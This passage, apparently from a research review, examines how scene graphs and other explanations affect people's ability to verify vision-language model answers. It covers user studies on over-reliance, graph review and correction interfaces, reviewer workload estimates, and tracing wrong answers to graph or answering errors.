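Users with the graph trust the model more and have higher verification accuracy, but their over-reliance rises from 40% to 70%. The graph has therefore made them worse at catching the model's mistakes. A researcher who reported only verification accuracy would miss this and call the graph a success.

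The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the model is right:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Here p is the share of the model's answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that users accept, and w is the share of wrong answers they accept. In the example, the graph raises a by 0.15 and w by 0.30, so it improves accuracy only if the model is right more than two thirds of the time. If the model were right half the time, the same changes in a and w would lower accuracy from 67.5% to 60%. Researchers should therefore report a and w separately, so that developers can estimate the graph's effect on accuracy with a better or worse model.

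### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

In many studies, researchers ask people whether an explanation helped them understand, which is easier than testing whether it did. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explain a model's predictions, with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The written explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The study did not test whether people read the charts correctly or could tell good predictions from bad ones. Whether the extra trust would help or harm people depends on how reliable the model is.

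In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and test results. They studied reasoning traces, the often very long texts that some language models write before they answer. Each of the 18 participants examined three traces from DeepSeek-R1, one for a reading question, one for a maths problem and one for a logic puzzle. Each participant saw one trace as raw text, one as nested blocks that opened with a click, and one as a timeline. For the blocks and the timeline, another model had divided the trace into phases and summarised them.

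| | Raw text | Nested blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer's correctness properly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Quality of strategy summary (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of self-checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ease of the task (median, 1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |

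The answers were so easy to check that almost everyone judged them correctly with raw text, which left little room for improvement. The most striking gain was in estimating how much of the trace the model spent checking its own work. This gain is the least informative, because both visualisations displayed that share and participants only had to read it off the screen.

Participants rated the timeline easiest, yet fewer people found the right step with it than with raw text. Of the 18 participants, 17 preferred one of the visualisations to the text. This preference is not evidence that they would catch more wrong answers, though they may have had good reasons for it, such as the lower effort they reported.

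Felder and colleagues also built a node-link diagram but dropped it after a pilot with four experts. One expert liked its arrows, but the others preferred the blocks and the timeline. In long traces, the diagram's lines crossed and readers had to search for the next node, with no benefit in return. This is only weak evidence against node-link diagrams of scenes, because a photograph, unlike a trace, has no natural reading order.

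### Finding errors in a reasoning graph

The most favourable result for graphs comes from mathematics. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 undergraduates to check worked solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They randomly assigned each student one of four formats:

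- **Plain text:** the solution as ordinary step-by-step prose.
- **Interactive text:** the same steps in separate blocks.
- **Interactive code:** each step as a line of simplified program code.
- **Interactive graph:** a node-link diagram in which nodes are quantities and edges are the operations that connect them.

The interactive formats also had buttons for moving through the steps, a summary of the problem, and a fixed colour for each quantity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the solutions. Each student saw ten, nine of which contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, a wrong operator or an invented value. The students marked each solution as correct or incorrect, and named the faulty step if they thought there was one.

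| Format | Verification accuracy | Faulty step identified | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on accuracy and on identifying the faulty step. None was significantly faster.

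These results are stronger evidence for interactive presentation than for graphs. Interactive text alone raised accuracy by 7.1 points over plain text. The graph added another 5.0 points, but the differences in accuracy among the interactive formats were not significant. The experiment included no static graph, so it cannot separate the effect of drawing the solution as a graph from that of the buttons, colours and summary.

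Because 90% of the solutions were faulty, a student who marked every solution as incorrect would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. The accuracy figures therefore measure almost entirely how well students rejected wrong solutions, and a format that only made them more suspicious would have scored well. The figures for identifying the faulty step are better evidence, since students need more than suspicion to work out which step is wrong. On that measure, students who saw the graph scored 19 points higher than those who saw plain text.

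Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test statistic and p-value for accuracy, for identifying the step and for time. Three sets of measurements are very unlikely to give identical results, so at least two of the reported results are probably copying errors. Separate statistics comparing individual formats with plain text support the gains in accuracy and in identifying the step.

Readers of a scene graph would have a different task. The students were checking the solution itself, and the problem statement next to it contained everything they needed. Someone who sees (plate, on, table) has to look at a photograph to find out whether it is true. The maths graph also contained any error in the solution, because the program built it from the same steps as the text, but a VLM's scene graph may not contain the error behind a wrong answer.

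### Explanations that make a model look competent

Earlier experiments were less encouraging. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) cites a large 2021 study by Kim and colleagues in which visual explanations did not enable people to distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. It also cites work from the same year by Gagan Bansal's team, in which highlighting words to explain a model's recommendations made people more likely to accept those recommendations, whether correct or not.

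Sieker and colleagues then tested whether explanations would help people notice a simple defect. They gave three visual question-answering models either a colour picture or a greyscale copy of it. Participants always saw the colour picture and did not know about the greyscale copies. They used only questions that a model answered correctly from the colour picture and incorrectly from the greyscale copy, so every answer in the greyscale condition was wrong.

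Eighty people saw the answers alone, and another 80 also saw the models' written explanations. They rated each model's abilities on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings in the greyscale condition, averaged over four combinations of model and dataset.

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognizing shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
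| Recognizing materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understanding the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The explanations raised every rating by a statistically significant amount. Some of these increases may be justified, because a greyscale picture still contains shapes and an explanation can show that the model recognized them. The increase for colours cannot be justified, because the models had no colour information, but their explanations still mentioned colours. For a greyscale landscape, one model's explanation described the trees as green, probably because trees usually are.

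A scene graph could easily have the same flaw, because the model can also add "green" to a tree node from general knowledge. The experiment comes close to testing this with one of its two datasets, whose training explanations are sentences built from scene graphs and regularly mention colours, shapes and materials. The explanations from models trained on this dataset still did not show that the models were working without colour. However, the participants read sentences, so the experiment does not show how they would have reacted to a graph.

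The ratings also remained near the bottom of the scale. Participants could see the pictures and presumably recognized that most of the answers were wrong. The explanations improved their impression of the models, but these ratings do not show that anyone accepted a wrong answer because of an explanation.

### Judging an answer without seeing the image

Explanations have more influence over people who cannot look at the image. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) showed people a question, an answer from the older VLM LLaVA-1.5 and the VLM's explanation, but not the image. Each participant judged ten answers, five right and five wrong, and could say they were unsure. Correct judgements earned a small bonus and incorrect ones reduced it.

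Some participants also saw a score for the quality of the explanation. He and colleagues calculated two:

visual fidelity = details that a second model confirms in the image / all details it checks

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the possible answers

To calculate visual fidelity, GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about visible details and answers them from the image. To calculate contrastiveness, GPT-4o hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation, and another model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each answer.

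Suppose a VLM explains the answer "a plate" by writing that a woman beside the table has put a plate on it. The second model confirms that there is a woman and that she is beside the table, but not that there is a plate on it, so visual fidelity is 2/3. If the answer options are "a plate", "a glass" and "a book", the explanation fits all three equally well once the word "plate" is hidden, so contrastiveness is about 1/3. The product of the two scores is about 0.22, which is low enough that the user should doubt the answer.

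The table gives results for 100 questions from A-OKVQA, a test that requires common sense and general knowledge. Three people judged each answer in each condition. The accuracy column excludes judgements marked "unsure", but the other two columns include them in their totals.

| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
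| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| The product of the two scores | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |
| Details marked as confirmed or unconfirmed | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% |

The combined score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced over-reliance by 15.4 points. He and colleagues report the same gains in the version they published in 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. People who saw the score still accepted 68 of 150 wrong answers.

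The random score reduced over-reliance by ten points, although it contained no information, because it made people more cautious in general. They also rejected more correct answers and were unsure more often, so their accuracy hardly changed. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would have credited the random score with two thirds of the real score's benefit. A scene graph could make people cautious in the same way, for instance by being hard to read.

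The format in the last row of the table is the closest to a scene graph. Participants saw up to two details that the second model had confirmed and up to two that it had not. This worked considerably better than showing visual fidelity as a number, which gave 62.9% accuracy. On questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, the marked details raised accuracy from 59.4% to 69.1%. An interface could mark triples in the same way, for example showing (woman, beside, table) as confirmed and (plate, on, table) as unconfirmed.

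Checking details may help less with stronger models. On A-OKVQA, the average visual fidelity of LLaVA's explanations was 0.18 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the difference was 0.085, and on questions from blind people it was only 0.024, which was not significant. GPT-4o was checking its own explanations and may have repeated some of its mistakes. A better model may also describe the image correctly but still answer wrongly, and checking the description would not reveal the error.

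In a separate experiment, participants judged each answer three times, first after seeing the answer alone, then after reading an explanation, and finally after seeing the scores. In the seven groups that worked on A-OKVQA, the average share of "unsure" judgements fell from about 71% to 24% after people read the explanation. Their combined accuracy on the answers they did judge was about 59% before and 61% after. The explanations made people more willing to decide, but their decisions were only slightly more accurate. People may have put off judging the harder answers until they had more information, so the explanations may have helped more than the small change in accuracy suggests.

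### Judging a model over many frames

A user may also want to know whether a model is reliable enough for a particular job before depending on any single answer. *IKIWISI* (Islam, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this purpose, partly for sighted people choosing a VLM to help a blind companion find their way. The user picks a video and up to 16 objects, and the tool draws a grid with a row for each object and a column for each of up to 16 frames. A cell is green if the model labels the object as present in that frame and red if it does not.

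The grid makes odd patterns easy to notice. If the cells for a traffic light are green in every frame except one, the user can point at the red cell to see that frame and check whether the traffic light is really missing. Users can also add "spy objects", which they know are not in the video, such as snow in an indoor scene. A row of green cells for snow shows that the model's output includes objects that are not there.

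Islam and colleagues asked 15 participants to rate each model's overall reliability. The ratings correlated with the models' measured performance, and participants needed to examine only a small fraction of the grid's cells, but this does not show that the grid helps someone judge a particular answer. The grid also leaves out relations between objects, so it could not show that a model had wrongly described the plate as being on the table.

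A designer could use triples as the rows instead. In a video of a woman carrying a plate past a table, (woman, holding, plate) should stay green and (plate, on, table) should stay red. A user could also add a spy triple, such as (book, on, table) when there is no book. The user could then test how the model reports relations without reading a new graph for every frame.

### When checking the graph is worthwhile

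Zhou and colleagues cite an argument that explanations are useful only if they enable people to verify a prediction step by step, and not merely to accept reasoning that sounds plausible. Whether people will do so depends largely on how much effort it takes. If a check reliably reveals errors, it is worth making when

q × L > c

where q is the probability that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and each accepted mistake wastes 60 seconds. A check is then worthwhile if it takes less than six seconds. An explanation that shortens a check from 30 seconds to five makes it worthwhile, whereas one that takes longer to check than the answer itself has no value for verification.

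A person who can see the example photograph can reject "a plate" by glancing at the table, so reading a graph first would only add work. An average Visual Genome graph has 21 relations, or about 63 words if each triple has three. Reading them takes about 16 seconds at 238 words per minute, the average reading speed that He and colleagues used to time their participants. The user must then still compare the relations with the image.

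A graph is more likely to save time when the evidence is hard to find. In a photograph of a crowded room, the relevant triple can lead the user to a small glass on a distant table. In a 30-second video, checking an answer about what someone did after putting down a plate may require watching the whole clip. Two triples linked to the right moments would let the user check it in a few seconds. A graph without links to the image or video would be much less useful, because the user would still have to search for the evidence.

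This kind of check covers only what is in the graph. If a VLM answers that nothing is on the table, no triple can confirm it, and the user has to look at the table. A graph of a video can also omit an event that happened between two others. The user may then confirm both triples and still accept a wrong answer about the order of events.

A graph can help a user check an answer even if it is not faithful to the model's reasoning. If a user follows (glass, on, table) to its box and sees the glass there, the answer "a glass" is right however the model reached it, so even a graph from a separate generator can help. Faithfulness matters when the user wants to know why an answer was wrong.

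A person who cannot see the image, such as a blind user or a supervisor who receives only a written log, has nothing to compare the triples with. The graph can still help them notice a contradiction, such as when it contains (glass, on, table) but the model answers "a plate". Agreement between the graph and the answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right, since both may come from the same mistake.

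These users need information from another source. A blind person sitting at the table can feel what is on it, or a sighted helper or second model can check the triples against the image. A second model has to be accurate and preferably should not make the same mistakes as the first. When He and colleagues had experts review GPT-4o's answers to the yes-or-no questions about visual details, 95% were correct. A blind user would need the result as a short spoken list. In the experiment, the researchers hid the image from online workers, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to blind people, who may have long experience of deciding when to trust such descriptions.

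### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments tests whether people judge a VLM's answer better when they see a scene graph next to it. Such a test would require at least three groups of people judging the same VLM answers to the same questions. One group would see only the written answer, another would also see a static scene graph, and the third would see the answer and the same graph with zooming, dragging and links to the image. Comparing the first two groups would measure the value of the graph, and comparing the last two would measure the value of the interactive features.

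About half of the answers should be wrong, so that the experiment measures both how often people accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. A fourth group could see the triples as a list, to test whether the drawing adds anything to the words. A fifth could see graphs altered to match every answer, whatever is in the photograph. If this group accepts more wrong answers than the group without a graph, the presence of a graph is persuasive in itself. The researchers should run the whole experiment once with the photograph visible and once with it hidden, because checking an answer takes such different amounts of effort in the two situations.

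The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a static graph reduces the acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 45%, about the size of the improvement from the combined score. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements of wrong answers in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170

if the judgements are independent. Judgements by the same person tend to be similar, which raises the number. If each person judges ten wrong answers and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the requirement is 1.9 times as high, or about 33 people per group.

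The interactive features will probably have a smaller effect. Detecting a further drop from 45% to 40% would take about 1,530 independent judgements per group, or about 290 people under the same assumptions. A study with 30 people per group could therefore show whether scene graphs have a large effect on over-reliance, but would probably miss a modest benefit from zooming or dragging.

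## Reviewing and correcting nodes and edges

A reviewer who finds a false triple can reject the answer that goes with it. If the interface accepts corrections, the reviewer can also repair the graph and, in some systems, ask for a new answer. The reviewer may be an ordinary user with one photograph or an employee who checks graphs all day.

### An order for the review

Suppose a VLM returns a graph of the example photograph with three nodes (woman, plate, table) and two triples, (woman, beside, table) and (plate, on, table). A reviewer can check it in four steps:

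1. Find each node's object in the photograph. The woman, the plate and the table are all there.
2. Compare each attribute with its object. If the graph describes the table as wooden, check that it is.
3. Read each triple in the direction of its arrow. The woman is beside the table, but the plate is not on it.
4. Turn from the graph to the photograph and look for what the graph lacks. Here it lacks the glass, (glass, on, table) and (woman, holding, plate).

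Reviewers check nodes first because attributes and relations depend on them. If the graph contains (vase, on, table) and the "vase" is really a glass, relabelling the node also corrects the edge. A reviewer who started with the relations might delete the edge and then have to put it back.

### Editing a graph and asking again

*Visual explainable artificial intelligence for graph-based visual question answering* (Künzel, Munz-Körner et al., 2025) presents a tool for inspecting a model that answers questions from a scene graph without receiving the image. The graphs come from GQA, so they do not show what a VLM perceived, but the tool lets users check a graph, edit it and ask the question again.

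The model is a graph neural network, which stores a list of numbers for each node and updates it using the numbers of neighbouring nodes. This one has five layers of updates, and in each layer an attention weight sets how much a neighbour contributes. The model then combines the nodes into one summary of the graph:

x_g = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(x_l · xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(x_l · xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for node i, x_l is a similar list for the question, and αᵢ is the node's weight. The weights add up to 1, and nodes that fit the question better get larger weights.

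The tool draws the graph over the photograph, with each node at the centre of its object's bounding box. After the user asks a question, the size of a node shows its weight, and the opacity of an edge shows its attention weight in a chosen layer. A side panel lists the five most likely answers with the model's confidence in each.

The node weights are a reasonable guide to where to look first. Künzel and colleagues set aside the answers "yes", "no", "left" and "right", which never appear in node labels. In 93% of the remaining cases, the model's answer shared a word with at least one node. In 82% of those cases, the node with the largest weight had the most shared words, or tied for the most. However, each node's numbers already contain information from its neighbours, so a large weight on a "table" node does not prove that the answer came from the table's own label. The edge weights were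 less useful, because the layer with a meaningful pattern, if there was one, varied from question to question.

Users can add, delete or relabel any element. In one example, a bird's node had no colour, and the model answered that the bird was "white" with 57% confidence. After the researchers added "gray" to the node, the model answered "gray" with 100% confidence. In another, the model could not identify what was under a desk until the researchers added (computer, under, desk).

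Künzel and colleagues list seven sources of wrong answers:

- no graph at all
- a missing object
- a missing attribute
- a missing relation
- a wrong label, such as "bear" on a man's beard
- a "ghost object" that is in the graph but not in the image
- a question with several right answers

The first four are omissions. The last required no correction to the graph: the model named carrots on a plate of mixed vegetables, while the dataset's expected answer was tomatoes.

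Ten experts from the researchers' own institution, five in visualisation and five in language processing and deep learning, then tried the tool. They first had to find two faulty graphs in the dataset. This took 9.5 minutes on average when they browsed the images and 7.5 minutes when they browsed a table of the model's answers. They decided for themselves what counted as faulty, so the study does not show how many errors they overlooked.

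Next, each expert tried to repair three graphs that the researchers had chosen because they led to wrong answers. This took six minutes on average, or about two minutes per graph, and the experts repaired all but one of the graphs. Most rated the node weights good or excellent, while a minority considered the edge weights of little or no use. Some experts objected that manual correction would scale poorly to large datasets. The study had no comparison group working without the tool.

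Künzel and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the model gave an acceptable answer, whether or not the graph was then correct. In one of their examples, the model answered "sky" when asked where some zebras were. Adding the attribute "sand" to a cloud changed the answer to "sand", and adding (zebra, on, ground) changed it to "ground". They accepted both answers, although only the second edit directly records where the zebras stand.

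This way of working could be harmful in oversight. A reviewer who wrongly believes the answer should be "a plate" can add (plate, on, table), get that answer, and take it as confirmation. Reviewers should therefore finish comparing the graph with the photograph before they ask the question again, and the system should keep the original graph. The method also depends on the model not having the photograph. A VLM that still has it may ignore the correction, much as the language models that Somov and colleagues tested often ignored edits to their own intermediate steps.

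### Looking for what is missing

A reviewer can check a false triple against the photograph, but has to think of a missing triple unprompted because nothing on the screen represents it. There are also far more places to look for omissions. Künzel and colleagues found that a typical GQA graph has about 15 objects and 10 to 20 relations, but 15 objects form 210 ordered pairs, and most of the unconnected pairs have no relation worth recording. Reviewers are therefore likely to overlook missing triples more often than false ones, although the expert study did not measure this.

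A large graph can still omit the object a question is about. The graph of a ski slope had 69 objects and 592 relations but no ski lift. When the researchers asked whether there was one, the model answered "no" with 100% confidence. They had to search the list of objects to confirm that the node was missing and not just too small to notice.

The interface can make some omissions visible. If it draws the nodes over the photograph, an object without a node stands out, at least in an uncrowded picture. It can also list objects without edges and unconnected clusters that may need connecting. Sorting graphs by size finds the emptiest ones, but it would not have found the ski slope. Among about 86,000 GQA images, 781 had empty graphs and another 2,738 had objects but no relations, or possibly 1,957 if the 2,738 includes the empty graphs.

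The interface could ask the reviewer to list what is on the table before it displays the graph. The reviewer would then notice that the glass is missing from the graph. This takes extra time, so it suits questions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

Reviewers also need to know when a graph is complete enough. Künzel and colleagues told their experts that a graph did not have to include everything, as long as it covered the main people and objects in the foreground and described the background. To review a single answer, the graph only needs to include everything in the photograph that could change that answer.

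### Drawing missing elements

Adding an element takes more work than deleting one. *SGDraw* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2022) compared its drawing interface with a reproduction of the one that Johnson's team used in 2015. In the older interface, people draw a box around each object and type its relations into text fields, without a live view of the graph. SGDraw lets them build the graph directly and copy a node with its attributes and relations.

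Fourteen graduate students drew graphs of images from Visual Genome, using each interface for a different image. SGDraw produced more elements per minute in all seven tasks. In one task, the rate was 4.9 with SGDraw and 2.1 with the other interface. The image in that task contained people with similar attributes and relations, so copying helped a good deal. The advantage was smallest for a simple image with little repetition. Participants gave SGDraw 78.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

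Zhang and colleagues conclude that SGDraw leads to more accurate descriptions, but they counted elements without scoring whether they were correct. Copying a node can also copy its mistakes. SGDraw does not require bounding boxes, which saves time but leaves the nodes unlinked to specific regions of the image.

An average Visual Genome graph has 82 elements (objects, attributes and relations), so drawing one at 4.9 elements per minute would take about 17 minutes. Correcting a mostly accurate graph should be much quicker, but the study did not test correction.

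### Rating, flagging or editing

Reviewers can rate a whole graph, flag single elements or edit them. Participants in the Berlin workshop preferred annotating single nodes and edges to giving one overall mark. Their preference makes sense because rating a graph "wrong" does not show which elements are wrong. For a graph with seven elements, that rating leaves 127 possible combinations of wrong elements.

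| Feedback | Example | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The graph is wrong | At least one element is wrong |
| Flagging | (plate, on, table) is wrong | Which element is wrong |
| Editing | Replace it with (woman, holding, plate) | Which element is wrong and what is true instead |

Reviewers can flag only what is in the graph. The interface therefore needs a separate way to report omissions, such as a button on the photograph for reporting a glass that the graph left out.

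In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) measured the effort and quality of similar kinds of feedback on sentences. Participants watched short clips from STAR and checked a description of each. Half the descriptions were correct, 25% had one error, 15% two, and 10% were completely wrong. Each person used one of four methods throughout: answering yes or no, selecting the wrong words, replacing them, or writing free text. They reviewed up to 100 clips in 30 minutes. The researchers excluded 13 people whose average quality was below 60% and analyzed the remaining 136.

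The quality score was the share of a sentence's parts, such as the subject, action, object and place, that the participant handled correctly. A yes-or-no answer scored 0 or 1. Answering yes or no was fastest, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and writing free text took longest, with no significant difference between them overall. Free text scored significantly higher on quality than the other three methods, partly because the scoring gave extra credit for correct details that the original sentence lacked.

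Free text had an advantage at first, but in the final quarter of the trials its quality fell below that of selecting and replacing words, both of which were more stable. People were also writing faster by then, which suggests they were putting in less effort. An interface for long review sessions should therefore let people edit individual nodes and edges and keep free text for comments that do not fit into a graph.

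The main analysis left out descriptions that were already correct, so its scores do not measure how often participants "corrected" something that was right. Shahriari and colleagues repeated the analysis with those descriptions included and found the same overall trends, but a designer would still want the rate of false corrections by itself.

They also trained two older VLMs to judge whether a description matched its clip. Without feedback, both were right 40% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 80% and 65% with yes-or-no feedback, and to 90% and 75% with free-text feedback. These gains are weak evidence that the models got better at judging videos, because the test had only ten clips and the prompt included the human feedback, which in the yes-or-no condition amounted to the answer. The models may have learned only to use the reviewer's verdict.

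The researchers also had a language model turn the feedback into full sentences. This helped when people had supplied the replacement words. When they had only answered yes or no, the language model had to invent the correction, and the accuracy of one VLM fell from 65% to 26%. If a reviewer only flags (plate, on, table), the interface should therefore not replace it automatically, but it can suggest alternatives for the reviewer to accept or reject.

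### Finding suspect elements automatically

A program can produce such suggestions and direct the reviewer to the elements most likely to be wrong. Thauvin and Herbin (2023), in *Knowledge Informed Sequential Scene Graph Verification Using VQA*, describe an early method. Their program selects a node or edge, looks up plausible labels for it, and turns each label into a yes-or-no question about the image, such as "Is there a plate on table?" A visual question-answering model scores each answer. The program combines this with a second score, based on how often the label occurs in similar triples in a training set:

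score = α × image score + (1 − α) × frequency score

The frequency score helps when the image is unclear, but it can also keep a common mistake from being corrected. In an invented example, the program checks the relation between a plate and a table. "On" has an image score of 0.2 and a frequency score of 0.9, because plates are usually on tables. "Near", which is true here, has 0.6 and 0.05. If α, the weight on the image score, is 0.5, "on" scores higher, 0.55 to 0.33. If α is 0.8, "near" scores higher, 0.49 to 0.34. A VLM that relied on general knowledge for the plate's position would have made the same mistake as the program with the lower α.

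Thauvin and Herbin tested the method by putting wrong labels into human-annotated graphs. With one error per graph, the simpler of their two versions included the right label in its top three suggestions for 81% of the wrong edges but only 36% of the wrong nodes. For nodes and edges combined, the figure was 59%. It fell to 46% with three errors per graph, because a wrong neighbour leads the program to consider the wrong labels.

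The method also pushed the right label out of the top three for about 4% of the elements that were correctly labeled to begin with. In a graph of 30 elements with one error, that is slightly more than one correct element, so a reviewer who trusted the suggestions could introduce as many errors as they removed. The program cannot add missing nodes, which leaves the hardest part of the review to people.

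Newer VLMs can do the same job without a table of frequencies. In a different test, the small models that Cui and colleagues used as judges rejected nearly all the deliberately false triples. A judge like this could sort a graph's triples so that the reviewer starts with the doubtful ones.

### How long a review takes

The time to review one graph is roughly

T = n × s + m + k × e

where n is the number of elements, s the seconds needed to check one, m the time spent looking for omissions, k the number of corrections and e the seconds per correction. No study discussed so far measured s or m for scene graphs, so the values below are assumptions.

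Reviewing and correcting a graph with 15 objects and 15 relations, with attributes kept inside the labels, would take about 145 seconds. This estimate assumes that checking each element takes three seconds, or 90 seconds in total, and that looking for omissions takes another 20. At the error rates of Yang and colleagues' pipeline, about 1.9 elements would be false. If one more element is missing and each correction takes 12 seconds, about the time per element in the faster SGDraw task, corrections add 35 seconds.

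The second row of the table assumes that the reviewer checks only the part of the graph relevant to the question, which has four objects and three relations, and spends five seconds looking for omissions. Errors and missing elements occur at the same rates as before. A working day contains six hours of reviewing.

| What the reviewer checks | Seconds per image | Images per day | Reviewers for 10,000 images a day |
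|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 145 | 149 | 68 |
| Relevant part | 34 | 635 | 16 |

Reviewers spend most of the time in the first row checking elements that turn out to be right, so showing them less of the graph saves more time than a faster editor would. If a program selected a tenth of the images for review, two people could check the relevant parts, but they would not see any errors in the other nine tenths.

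The estimate is probably optimistic. It assumes a constant pace for six hours, but the quality of feedback in Shahriari and colleagues' study declined within 30 minutes. It also assumes only one reviewer per image, as in SenBen. Having two people check every graph would double the staff needed.

### Correcting an output before it takes effect

Künzel and colleagues designed their tool mainly for developers who want to improve a dataset or model, and Shahriari and colleagues collected feedback for training. In both cases the corrections affect later answers, so the work is data cleaning. Review becomes human oversight when the reviewer can change or stop the current output before anyone acts on it.

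Suppose a household robot has to clear a table and asks the VLM what is on it. For the review to count as oversight, the system has to withhold the answer "a plate" until the reviewer has finished. If the answer comes from the graph alone, the reviewer can replace the incorrect (plate, on, table) with (glass, on, table) and have the system answer again. If the graph is post-hoc, editing it doesn't change the answer, so the reviewer needs a way to change the answer directly. The robot needs the right answer first, but the corrected edge may also give a clue to what went wrong.

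Reviewers must also be able to stop an answer without repairing the graph, for example when the photograph is too dark to show what is on the table. The designer has to decide what happens when nobody responds in time, because if the system releases the answer by default, it will go out unreviewed whenever the reviewer is too busy to respond.

Reviewing the whole graph takes too long for some uses. A delay of 145 seconds may be acceptable for a report that goes out the next morning, but a person chatting with a VLM is unlikely to wait that long, and a moving robot often cannot. In those settings, a reviewer can check the few triples relevant to a risky action and leave the rest for later.

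## Tracing a wrong answer to the step that caused it

Suppose a reviewer replaces (plate, on, table) with (glass, on, table), and the system then answers "a glass" instead of "a plate". This corrects the answer and gives the reviewer evidence about where the first one went wrong. Error attribution relies on such comparisons, in which someone changes one step, keeps the others fixed and checks whether the answer becomes right. They work best when one step turns the photograph into a graph and a separate step answers from the graph.

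### Types of error

A wrong final answer rarely shows which step caused it. *Do You See Me* (2025) lists perception, reasoning and arithmetic as sources of error that a score for final answers can hide. A finer list is more useful for a system that answers from a scene graph, and the table applies one to the example photograph.

| Error | Example | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | The graph has no glass | Producing the graph |
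| False object | The graph has a book, but the photograph does not | Producing the graph |
| Wrong attribute | The graph describes a wooden table as metal | Producing the graph |
| Wrong relation | The graph has (plate, on, table) | Producing the graph |
| Faulty reasoning | The graph has (glass, on, table), but the system misreads it and answers "a plate" | Answering |
| Graph ignored | The graph has (glass, on, table), but the system answers "a plate" because plates are often on tables | Answering |
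| Ambiguous question | The photograph shows two tables, and the question does not specify which | The question |
| Wrong reference answer | The system answers "a glass", but the answer key has "a plate" | The test |

*From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) uses a similar list of perception errors but adds miscounting objects and misreading text in the image. In a scene graph, a wrong count appears as missing or false objects, and misread text as a wrong attribute. The list is part of a prompt that asks a model to judge whether another model's output contains a perception error. Such a judge can describe an error, but it does not test whether the error changed the answer. For example, a graph might wrongly describe the wooden table as metal, but that error is irrelevant to a question about what is on the table.

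Developers can easily overlook the last two rows of the table, because they tend to assume the model is wrong when its answer doesn't match the answer key. STAR, the dataset whose videos the players watched at the Berlin workshop, shows how often the key can be wrong. A program generated its questions and answers, and three crowd workers reviewed each question. According to *STAR*, the workers' choices matched the generated answers for 78.5% to 85.3% of questions, depending on the type. The final dataset excludes the questions that failed this review, but a company that generates its own test questions may not review them this way.

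### Correcting the graph and asking again

To trace one wrong answer, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Check that the question has one right answer and that the reference answer is correct.
2. Run the answering step several times with the original graph, to see how often the wrong answer recurs.
3. Have someone correct the graph against the photograph, preferably without knowing which answer the test expects.
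4. Run the answering step the same number of times with the corrected graph, and change nothing else.

There are four possible outcomes:

| | The new answer is right | The new answer is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The graph had errors** | The errors in the graph caused the wrong answer | The answering step fails even with a correct graph, and the graph's errors may have contributed |
| **The graph was already correct** | The answering step is unreliable and fails on some runs | The answering step is at fault |

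The repeated runs matter because many models generate text partly at random. If the system answers "a plate" in nine of ten runs with the original graph and in one of ten with the corrected graph, the correction very probably changed the answer. If it answers "a plate" in five of ten runs with either graph, the answer could change by chance in a single rerun and lead an investigator to blame the wrong step.

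In the first case, the graph has three nodes (woman, plate, table) and two triples, (woman, beside, table) and the false (plate, on, table). The answering step receives only this graph and the question, and answers "a plate". The reviewer deletes the false triple, then adds a glass node and the triples (glass, on, table) and (woman, holding, plate). The system now answers "a glass", so the error was in the graph.

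The reviewer made several changes, and the developer may want to know which of them mattered. Suppose the answering step simply names everything that the graph places on the table:

| Change to the graph | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | "a plate" |
| Delete (plate, on, table) | "nothing" |
| Add the glass and (glass, on, table) | "a plate and a glass" |
| Make both changes | "a glass" |
| Add only (woman, holding, plate) | "a plate" |

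The wrong answer therefore had two causes, a wrong relation and a missing object. If a developer trained the graph generator only to stop misplacing plates, the system would answer "nothing" the next time. The graph also omits (woman, holding, plate), but that error did not affect this answer.

If the generator has several parts, the same method can trace the error to one of them. The developer can give the relation predictor the correct objects and see whether it now produces (glass, on, table). If it does, the object detector caused the false graph.

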